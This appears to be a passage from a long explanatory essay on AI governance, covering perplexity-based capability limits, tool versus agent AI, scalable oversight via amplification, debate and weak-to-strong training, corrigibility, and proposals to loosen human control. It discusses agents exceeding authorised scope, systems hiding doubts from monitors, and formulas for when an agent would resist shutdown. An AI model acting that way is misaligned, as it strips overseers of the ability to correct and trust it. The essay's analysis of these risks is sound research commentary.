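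OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote eight days earlier, gives a better idea of how it might work. Developers would agree on a measure, a first limit and what they had to achieve before going past it, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once they had achieved that, they could continue to the next limit. Pachocki puts monitorability first because he expects present auditing methods to get worse as models improve. But he did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

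### Is perplexity the right measure?

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier. The right-hand column below converts it back into the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equivalent choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
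| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences in perplexity look tiny though the models are very different, which is part of the measure's appeal. Ordinary tests quickly become too easy, as most of those used for GPT-3 had by the time of GPT-4. Developers can keep measuring perplexity, and they can do so without knowing which new ability to look for.

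But the scores don't predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki himself doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which score, Yudkowsky said in a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Mowshowitz also points out that a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The two models have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Pachocki agrees that such reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

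Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model surpasses people, which is what the proposal is supposed to limit. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. A novelist would be bad at predicting the next token of that code but might still understand a family quarrel better than any model. To set a limit relative to people, developers would have to compare models with people on skills that matter for control, such as planning, persuasion and finding mistakes.

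Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's test were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so two equal falls in the score could raise the risk by very different amounts.

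Comparing scores between companies is also awkward. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which can be compared directly with OpenAI's only because Microsoft cuts up text in the same way and OpenAI lent it the test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which would account for different ways of cutting up text. A common limit would also give companies a reason to want high scores instead of the low ones they now like to report, and they could easily make a model predict a particular text badly.

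These faults matter less if perplexity is used only to decide when a safety review happens. A company whose score had fallen sharply would have to stop and show that it could monitor the new model, whatever the model turned out to be good at. Perplexity is a reasonable trigger for a review, alongside direct tests of ability that would catch progress from reasoning, but it doesn't show how much smarter than people an AI should be.

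### Restricting what AI can do and know

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, would restrict what an AI agent may do and which secrets it can read. He thinks intelligence is mostly the wrong thing to limit (*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, 2026). He calls the actions open to the agent its "control", but "reach" is less confusing here, because reducing it gives people more control.

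With intelligence I, knowledge K and reach C, each scored from 0 to 1, Luuk describes an agent's impact as

IKC + KC + C

The first term covers discoveries, the second covers existing recipes, and the third covers brute power, which even an unintelligent agent can use if it is given it. The sum equals C × (1 + K + IK), so halving an agent's reach halves its impact. Raising its intelligence from nothing to the maximum increases its impact by at most 50%. This limit holds only if the agent's knowledge and reach stay the same, and a very intelligent agent might be good at increasing both.

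Luuk also simulated agents searching for useful discoveries among many ideas that lead nowhere. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, an agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the ideas are productive. Its chance of a productive pick is

β + (1 − β)r

If 5% of ideas are productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 90.5% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 14.5% of the time, so the first agent is about six times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare productive ideas become. In the simulations, it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

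Every agent also had to wait for its tests. Even one that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were quick, as in software. Requiring authorisation slowed the clever agent more than its rival, because the clever agent had been wasting so little time. In software, the requirement cut the clever agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

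The result depends heavily on Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only which idea an agent tests. A good scientist may also think of a quicker test, or one experiment that settles ten questions. Luuk accepts that fast digital work weakens his case, and he recommends adding physical steps to the process. He also accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. So his restrictions would probably hold for longer if people limited intelligence too, and OpenAI's limit would be safer if the systems below it had little reach.

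### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought the instruction "just make suggestions" was much harder to follow than it sounded. Google Maps searches a limited set of roads, while a tool that could cure cancer would have too many possible plans to check one by one. It would need clever ways to search through them, and might have to do original research and write its own programs.

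He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much that could involve. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. No human brain could have found those solutions by its own methods of planning, so people had to invent a better method and run it on computers. A tool that improved on human plans would need to be able to make similar inventions, and its internal workings would then look much like an agent's.

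Designing the tool's report to the user is no easier. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the honest answer may be a tree of billions of possible moves. The designers could instead reward the tool for plans that people find easy to understand, or for predictions that turn out to be accurate, but either reward can go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

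The example works because the tool chooses its words for their effect on the patient. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to choose an action on its merits and then describe it, without calculating what the description would make people do. If developers can keep that calculation separate from the choice of action, the suicidal advice never scores well. But Yudkowsky is right that they can't do this just by calling the system a tool. A language model that learns from users' ratings, for example, already learns which words please them.

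The explanation also matters less when people can safely judge a suggestion by its results, for instance by testing a proposed protein in a lab.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for achieving a goal should use every resource the AI's owner has, including the AI itself. A perfectly honest tool might therefore recommend that its owner let it act. The owner could refuse, but would have to keep rejecting advice that may well be good.

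### Why tools may lose to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks most owners will let their AI act without human review. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts with speed. If a person's review takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. In general, if review takes a fraction h of the time, improving everything else can make the whole system at most 1/h times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

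People may also stop contributing much when they work with AI. In "advanced chess", human players team up with programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters did well by picking among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, including mistakes as basic as clicking on the wrong square.

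Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. A system that can choose what to read next, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever data it gets. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

Language models fit this argument only partly. GPT-4 got most of its knowledge by predicting text, without choosing any actions in the world. But most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came from later training, including training in how to reason, which involves choosing what to think about next. A model that has learned to choose its steps in a proof can still hand the proof to a person and stop. So developers may need some of the methods Gwern describes to get the best performance, but they don't have to give the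 finished system access to a bank account.

His economic argument is harder to answer, because customers generally want a finished job rather than advice about it. But the law can change which system is more profitable. Suppose an agent earns its owner £1 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% chance each year of causing £200 million of damage. The expected damage is £2 million a year, so an owner who is fully liable would choose the tool. But a company worth only £50 million can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is at most £0.5 million a year, and the agent is again more profitable. Aguirre's liability rules would therefore work best for moderate harms. For damage greater than any company could pay for, governments would need something like his caps, or compulsory insurance.

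### Who would keep to a shared limit?

AI companies might all be better off if they kept to a limit, but each might still be tempted to cross it first. Altman, Brockman and their former colleague Ilya Sutskever knew this when they wrote *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. They suggested a cap on how much capability could grow each year, but thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult. Building it was getting cheaper and more groups were trying, so stopping them might require global surveillance, and even that might fail.

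Karnofsky replied to an early version of this objection that someone reckless enough to release a powerful agent to beat his rivals would probably also ignore any theory of how to make it safe. He concluded that the remedy was security that would stop people from launching such agents. This is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to develop the theory, but the security still has to be built.

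OpenAI's limit may be easier to keep than a permanent ban, because a company that waits can expect to be allowed to go further later. It would also need to know that its rivals were waiting. The published scores help with this, although companies measure themselves and may have reasons to withhold the results. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic can't easily publish its scores before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market flotation ends. Companies can also act alone, at least for a while. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

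### The drift towards agents

So far, developers have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. The first version of ChatGPT mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had hoped such systems would. By March 2025, Aguirre reported, the big companies had informally named 2025 "the year of the agent". They then released agents more and more quickly and gave them more autonomy. OpenClaw is an agent that anyone can download and modify. In early 2026, it and the projects based on it were growing faster than almost any earlier open-source software.

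*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the shift from tools to agents partly to business, because users want agents, and partly to training, because AIs that learn to be more effective also tend to become more driven. The business explanation is well supported, but the training explanation is more speculative, since a model can get better at hard problems without becoming driven to act between questions. In 2026, agents under test acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites one such case, the incident at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, as an example of a risk that does not come from malicious humans.

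In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz understood OpenAI's earlier position as assuming that AI could remain a "mere tool" indefinitely, with humans directing it, and he didn't see how that could work. OpenAI's new proposal doesn't depend on that assumption and would allow agents that are not too far ahead of the people using them.

Tools may still be able to compete, despite the drift toward agents. Companies have put most of their effort into agents, and nobody has yet had to pay for a major accident. Many firms also hold back from using agents because they doubt that the technology is reliable or secure, so a more predictable product might appeal to them.

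### What would show that a tool can compete?

AI tools should compete best in work that is already slow for reasons other than human review. If a laboratory experiment takes a hundred days, a day of review adds only 1% to the time, whereas even a minute of review would ruin a share-trading business. A non-agentic system could therefore be competitive in medicine or materials science even if it is hopeless in share trading, so results in one field are not enough to judge the whole idea.

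A fair trial would compare two systems with the same training data and computing power, one built like Scientist AI and the other a normal agent. Researchers could test Gwern's claim that agents learn better by asking both systems to predict the results of experiments that nobody had run yet. If the agent were clearly ahead, and the gap grew with larger models, the case for tools would be much weaker.

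The harder test is to compare finished work. For example, two teams of scientists could spend a year looking for a better battery, one using the AI tool and the other using AI agents that needed little supervision. The organisers would assess the harm from each team's mistakes as well as the batteries it produced. They would also have to check that the team with the tool had not secretly connected it to a program that carried out its suggestions, because a losing team would have good reason to do so.

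## The case that each generation of AI can help people oversee the next

If agents turn out to be much more useful than tools, people will probably build them, and will then have to oversee work that nobody could check alone. Optimists about scalable oversight think each generation of AI could help people check the next. People can judge the first generation themselves and, once they trust it, use it to help check the second, then use the second to help check the third. Expert witnesses help a judge with no training in chemistry decide a dispute over a drug patent, and AI might similarly help people oversee a system they could never understand unaided.

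### Splitting a question into parts

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted to train AI for tasks that people can neither do well nor judge well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An expert may judge the designs poorly overall, and she would have to wait ten years to learn from each choice. But she can ask which design costs more, which serves more people and what might go wrong with each. She can then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and keep splitting the one about maintenance until she reaches a question such as what a similar city paid to repair its buses last year.

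The method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a question, puts several smaller questions to the current model, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, because the person's time is expensive.
3. The imitator and several copies of the current model answer a large number of questions as a team.
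4. Developers train the current model to give the team's answers by itself. Researchers call this step distillation.

At first the model's replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can do without help. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. The team is always only a little cleverer than the model alone, but the gains add up. If each question splits into five and the process goes down ten levels, the final model imitates a team that would have answered nearly ten million questions at the bottom level. Nobody has to assemble that team, because each round adds only one level.

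The team doesn't have to be efficient either. Even if ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, developers can train the model on the team's answers and repeat the process. If the model kept every 10% gain, its ability would grow more than tenfold in 25 rounds. But it will lose some of the gains because it imitates the team imperfectly, and progress stops when those losses are as large as the gains from teamwork.

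The person also decides what counts as a good answer. No formula shows how much noise to accept for a cheaper fare, so the person decides that when combining the replies. The model is supposed to learn those values along with the skill. Christiano and colleagues didn't test this part, because they tried the method only on toy problems, with a simple program in the person's place.

The finished model learns to give the team's answers but may reach them by a completely different route, so people can't check an answer just by reading back through the parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which a person uses the model's help to inspect the model whenever training changes it.

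People may also lose some knowledge when they split a task. An engineer with thirty years' experience might look at a whole map and sense that one station will be dangerously crowded, without being able to name the smaller question that would have revealed it. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* applies this worry to oversight. People understand one another partly through knowledge they can't put into words, and an overseer who sees only fragments may lose it. Christiano accepted that some abilities would be lost. The essay's objection is that what remained might not be corrigible enough, in which case the method would pass on a worse overseer than it started with.

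### A debate before a human judge

Amplification needs someone to think of the right smaller questions, while debate gives an opponent a reason to find them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win. The master in Wiener's example needed to know that his second Greek was honest. Under debate, he would instead reward each Greek for exposing the other's mistakes or lies.

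They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. The first system suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge changes her mind twice, but she never has to compare beaches, flights and hotels, because each system raises only the point it thinks will decide the matter.

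The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1, shows how this could work even if the judge knows far less than the debaters. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose one system claims there are 169. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The correct figures are 95 and 73, so the liar has to inflate one of them, and says 95 and 74. The opponent challenges the upper half, and the liar splits it into 37 and 37, though the second figure should be 36. After about ten splits, the liar has to claim that a particular number, such as 851, is prime. The judge only has to check that 851 is 23 times 37. A dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 splits.

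Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Let H be a judge who can work quickly but not for very long, and let q be the question. If one system makes a statement x and the other replies with y, the first can be sure of winning when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that convinces the judge whatever the reply y is. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Alone, such a judge can solve only problems that can be solved quickly. If a single system proposes answers, she can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With enough rounds of perfect debate, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need modest memory but may take an astronomical amount of time.

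In the original debate scheme, the honest side might need far more time than any real debater has, which would give a liar an easy way to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes versions in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar who uses vastly more.

The judge may be a harder problem. She might cling to a false belief she held before the debate, whatever the debaters say. She also has to judge disputes about things she doesn't understand. In one example, a debate over a proof thousands of pages long comes down to a single inference about "free functors". A judge who has never heard of a functor might still check that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept, though Irving and colleagues expected their readers to feel uneasy about this. Checking a single inference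 would help much less with a question like whether a peace treaty will last, where the answer depends on weighing many pieces of weak evidence.

The two debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger may tell lies that the weaker can't refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they probably overlook the same flaws, so a debate between them protects people better from a lie than from a mistake that both copies make.

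### Getting good answers from bad labels

Amplification and debate try to improve the judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how much people could achieve with a judge who remains weak.

They used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large one in place of the future AI. The small model first learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. The researchers trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Their measure is the share of the gap that the flawed labels recover:

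share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its flawed labels 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. In OpenAI's tests, the share of the gap closed depended heavily on the task.

A student can beat its supervisor because it may already have most of the knowledge it needs. Suppose that someone with weak French labels a thousand sentences as polite or rude and gets a third of them wrong. A fluent speaker can probably work out from the labels which distinction she had in mind, and will then label new sentences better than she does because he already knows French. Similarly, a model that can write complicated programs may already be able to tell whether a program does what the user asked, and people may only need to draw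 that ability out.

He could also learn the wrong lesson. If she always mistakes formal insults for politeness, he may conclude that she wants him to predict her labels, mistakes included. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) showed that, in its mathematical model, the student's improvement is measured by its misfit, or how far it departs from the supervisor's labels. A student that reproduced every label would gain nothing. This is awkward for an overseer, who sees only that the student disagrees with her and can't easily tell whether it has corrected her or misunderstood.

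*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student model can outperform its teacher because the two models combine different knowledge. That would explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a teacher with 70%. If so, a supervisor has less to teach a student that closely resembles it, and successive generations from one company may be very alike.

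Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it will be easy for them to imitate human mistakes. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human-level work on the tasks in question, but there is no superhuman work to train future models on, so any abilities they have beyond human level may be harder to draw out.

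### The ravine and the balance beam

All these methods leave some faults in the new system. Christiano thought that a sufficiently corrigible system would help remove them. He used the word broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). In his sense, a corrigible system respects the off switch, and also helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals would want its successor to have the same slightly wrong goals. A corrigible agent would want its successor to have its overseer's goals. Even if it has only a rough idea of what those are, it knows that the overseer would prefer the successor to have a better one. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction. Developers don't have to make a system perfectly corrigible, because one that starts out close enough will tend to become more corrigible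 over successive generations.

A simple sum shows what this would achieve. Suppose that each generation inherits a fraction a of the previous one's faults, F, and adds b new ones:

next F = aF + b

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, a system with 10 faults has successors with 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the number keeps falling towards 2. If nobody corrects anything, a is 1 and every generation adds another fault. The basin therefore doesn't require perfect correction, but the system does have to keep helping, and a fault in its willingness to help could push a back up to 1.

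Christiano expected willingness to be corrected to be fairly easy to learn. A system doesn't need a deep theory of human values to predict that people dislike being deceived, or that someone who presses the off switch wants the system to turn off, and more capable systems should predict this even better. He had in mind an agent that cares directly about what its overseer wants from each action. He thought an agent that allowed correction only because it shared its overseer's long-term goals would be much more fragile, since a small disagreement about those goals would make them opponents.

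### Would corrigibility survive reflection?

Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then reconsider corrigibility once it was smarter and draw some extreme conclusion from it. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasoned, rather than being a rule it examined. He granted that learned corrigibility could still fail in unfamiliar situations and could not by itself protect against such failures.

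Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks the unfamiliar situations are the whole problem. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, though it will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder soon fixes every leak that appears on the lake, and after that he can learn nothing more from testing there. AI developers similarly test a system before it has done years of research, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. They can train away the bad behaviour they find, but this may only teach the system to pass the test.

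Gillen warns that an AI with a habit of deferring to people might drop it, just as people drop habits they discover they don't endorse. Someone may behave in ways that please his parents for years, then think about it properly and stop. Or he may consult an imaginary mentor only while he believes that the mentor knows more than he does. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) also expects corrigibility to become harder to train into AI as systems get smarter.

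One reader replied that a system could notice such a change as it began and warn its developers. Gillen agreed that this might sometimes happen, but thought most such changes are too sudden, because by the time someone sees that he doesn't endorse a habit, he is already likely to drop it. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, first realising that they were wrong about some narrow point or suspecting that they will change their minds. Gillen accepted the comparison, likening the developers to a pastor who tries to bring the doubter back, and agreed that the pastor sometimes succeeds.

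That concession matters because people can choose to make changes gradually and look for doubts as they go. But Gillen also argues that a system clever enough to know it is being watched could hide its doubts. He bases his conclusion that this route is "near guaranteed to fail" on imagining many ways a hidden flaw could pass every test, and he admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. Neither he nor Christiano can show how often training produces a system that really wants correction rather than one that merely accepts it for now.

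The researcher Max Harms would try to improve the odds by making corrigibility the system's only goal, so that no other goal competes with it. Hardly anyone has tested this in practice, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead describes a way to rewrite an existing goal so that the agent accepts changes to it.

### What must hold at every step

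Whichever methods people use, they can hand oversight from one generation to the next only if four things are true each time:

- **The current overseer is trustworthy.** People and their AI assistants must report the faults they find, and the assistants must not be working for some aim of their own.
- **The next system's gain in ability is small enough to judge.** An overseer who can follow most of what the new system does may be able to check the rest with help, but a sudden leap could leave her with nothing to start from.
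- **Faults do not accumulate.** Each generation must correct old faults at least as fast as it adds new ones, including faults that nobody has noticed.
- **There is time to stop.** People must find a serious fault before it does irreparable damage or spreads to the next generation, and they must be willing to halt work when they find one.

These conditions can conflict. Suppose people want a system a thousand times as capable as today's on some scale. They need 10 generations if capability doubles each time, and 73 if it grows by 10% each time. If each doubling carries a 1% risk of losing control, they have about a 90% chance of keeping control through all ten. With the smaller steps, that chance is 86% if each step carries a 0.2% risk, and 93% if each carries a 0.1% risk. Smaller steps therefore help only if each one is much safer, in this example by more than a factor of seven. They also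 take longer, which gives rivals a chance to overtake.

### From superalignment to 2026

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than they are, so existing alignment methods would not be enough. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the problem. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a huge scale. *AISN 14* explains that this researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a still more capable one, and so on.

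The plan depended mostly on the first condition, because people would check one human-level researcher very carefully and rely on it for nearly everything afterwards. The team published its weak-to-strong experiments that December. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, with more than three years of the four-year plan left.

Work on the idea continued after the team ended. By 2026 developers were increasingly using AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety tests, so their staff could find both the models and the system of oversight hard to understand. Researchers were also still working on debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a less demanding version of the plan, called "AI for AI safety". People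 would need enough control over an AI's motives and options to use its work safely, and would put much of that work into making the next generation safe.

The laboratories have become more cautious about speed. In 2023 OpenAI aimed to solve the problem by July 2027, but in November 2026 it proposed a movable limit that would turn the second and fourth conditions into rules, if other companies agreed to them. Anthropic's 14-day wait between generations also gives some time to stop, though a fault that took a month to appear would show up after the wait had ended.

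## The case against making permanent control the goal

Scalable oversight and limits on AI are both meant to keep people in control. Some people reject that aim, or at least the idea that control should last for ever. They may think that AI systems can earn more freedom, that a deal with a powerful system would be safer than a struggle with it, or that it would be wrong to keep a mind in permanent service. Someone could accept any one of these arguments without the others.

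### Control that loosens as trust grows

People could watch AI closely at first and check it less as its record improves, as a hospital does with a new surgeon. Supporters of this idea often mention self-driving cars, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They say people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps immoral, to withhold control from an AI that had proved better than people at preventing disasters.

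Mills's unnamed sources say that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei said in February that people would really want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

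Amodei called the report absurd. He wrote that people have always defended autocracy by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions, and that the case against it "applies word for word against governance by AI" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The distinction is reasonable, but some jobs fall on both sides of it, since an AI that sets a hospital's budget is also deciding who gets treated.

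Other people expect a handover without wanting one. A worker at a big AI laboratory told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he would not prefer rule by an AI, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared human extinction more. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave the lecture that OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks people in the industry share this view because a handover seems inevitable to them, not because they think it good. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses "handoverism" for the idea that humanity will, or should, hand over control gently and by choice. The word covers both a prediction and a recommendation, and evidence for the prediction does not support the recommendation.

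Altman and Brockman reject both. In early November, Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this should limit AI progress, according to The Tribune. He also opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding, which resembles one possible economy that Amodei sketched in a 2024 essay. Later that month, on stage with Brockman at a *New York Times* conference, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Business Today reported that he wanted to prevent accidental as well as deliberate handovers, and thought any plan would have to deal with competitive pressure. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that they wanted every leading laboratory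 to promise the same.

Altman had been more relaxed about his own company in February, when he said that he eventually wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, according to *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026). That would hand over only one company, not a society, and the board could presumably dismiss an AI chief executive. But if every large company had one, and none could go back to a slower human without falling behind, the result would look a lot like the handover he now opposes.

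The case for growing trust is strongest when a system makes many similar decisions and people can count its mistakes. If it has made n independent decisions without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3/n

Three thousand decisions without a failure suggest a failure rate below one in a thousand. A fleet of self-driving cars could make that many trips in a day, but an AI that made twelve major decisions a year about a country's nuclear weapons would take 250 years to reach that number. Even then, the estimate would hold only if future decisions resembled past ones.

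The record also covers only one model, which its developer may replace within months. That model may have behaved well only because it was too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Sam Altman said in an interview covered by Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they can carry on training because their model is "a nice guy".

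Mistaken trust does less harm if people can withdraw it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate decisions may still have the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a loss of influence that people have no realistic way to reverse, even if everyone stays alive and prosperous. So a hospital that lets an AI choose its patients' doses has given up little as long as its doctors still know how to choose them.

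People who can take back a system's freedom still control it. Growing trust is therefore an alternative to permanent control only if people eventually give up that power too, and it is hard to see what they would gain by doing so. If a system never needed correcting, the power might be useless, but keeping it would cost little beyond training people to step in, such as doctors who would hardly ever choose a dose themselves.

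In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian version of his piece for *The New York Times*, the columnist Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a deal. If they press a red button, China will move so far ahead of them in technology and wealth that they can barely understand what is happening at the frontier. They will become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they can never take back control. Some people would refuse because they don't trust China to keep its side of the deal. Anyone who would refuse even with a perfect guarantee must value control for its own sake, and no safety record would persuade them to give it up to an AI.

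### Bargaining with a machine

People could also try to make peace more profitable than conflict, even for a system they don't trust. The earlier sum about shutdown shows how this might work. In it, an agent had a reason to resist when

q > (1 − p) + c/V

where p is the chance that people will switch it off, q is its chance of winning, c is the cost of trying and V is what the task is worth to it. If trying costs nothing and nervous people raise p from 10% to 40%, the agent needs to be only 60% sure of winning before it resists, instead of 90%. People who fear a system may therefore make it more dangerous by threatening to switch it off, which gives them a better reason to fear it.

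Now suppose that people promise the agent something worth B if it never resists, whether or not they switch it off. An agent that wants to cure malaria, for example, might get a research fund that would carry on without it. It now has a reason to resist only when

q > (1 − p) + (B + c)/V

If the task is worth 100 and the chance of shutdown is 40%, a fund worth 20 raises the threshold from 60% to 80%. A fund worth 40 removes the reason to resist, because it makes up for the agent's entire expected loss from shutdown.

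The agent also has to believe that people will keep their promise. People usually deal with this problem through contracts and courts, and an AI could use those itself if it had legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that states already grant legal personality to many things that are not human, including companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He thinks most legal systems could grant it to AI as well.

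Chesterman mentions a Roman precedent that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have discussed. A slave was not a legal person, but his master could give him a *peculium*, a fund to manage, which let him do business as more than his master's agent. Wiener's Greek slave might have run a shop this way. But the fund belonged to the master, who could take it back, so a *peculium* would give an AI little protection if its owners changed their minds.

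Chesterman would not make AI systems legal persons at present. The usual reason for doing so is to settle who pays when an AI causes harm, but he thinks companies would use legal personhood to blame their machines. The maker of a self-driving car could argue that the car should pay for a crash. He calls this an empty formality if the car owns nothing, citing Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Owning nothing would also ruin a bargain with an AI system, because the system would have nothing to lose by breaking its word. Giving the system property would solve both problems, but it could use that property to become more powerful.

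An AI may not need legal personality to make a simple deal. Chesterman notes that software already makes contracts on behalf of people without being a legal person. Human trustees could run the malaria fund, although the AI would have to rely on their honesty because it could not take them to court.

A bargain is least reliable with the systems people have most reason to fear. So far, the agent could win only the chance to finish its task. Suppose that by winning it could also take things from people that are worth W to it. An agent that was certain to win at no cost would then keep the bargain only if

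B ≥ pV + W

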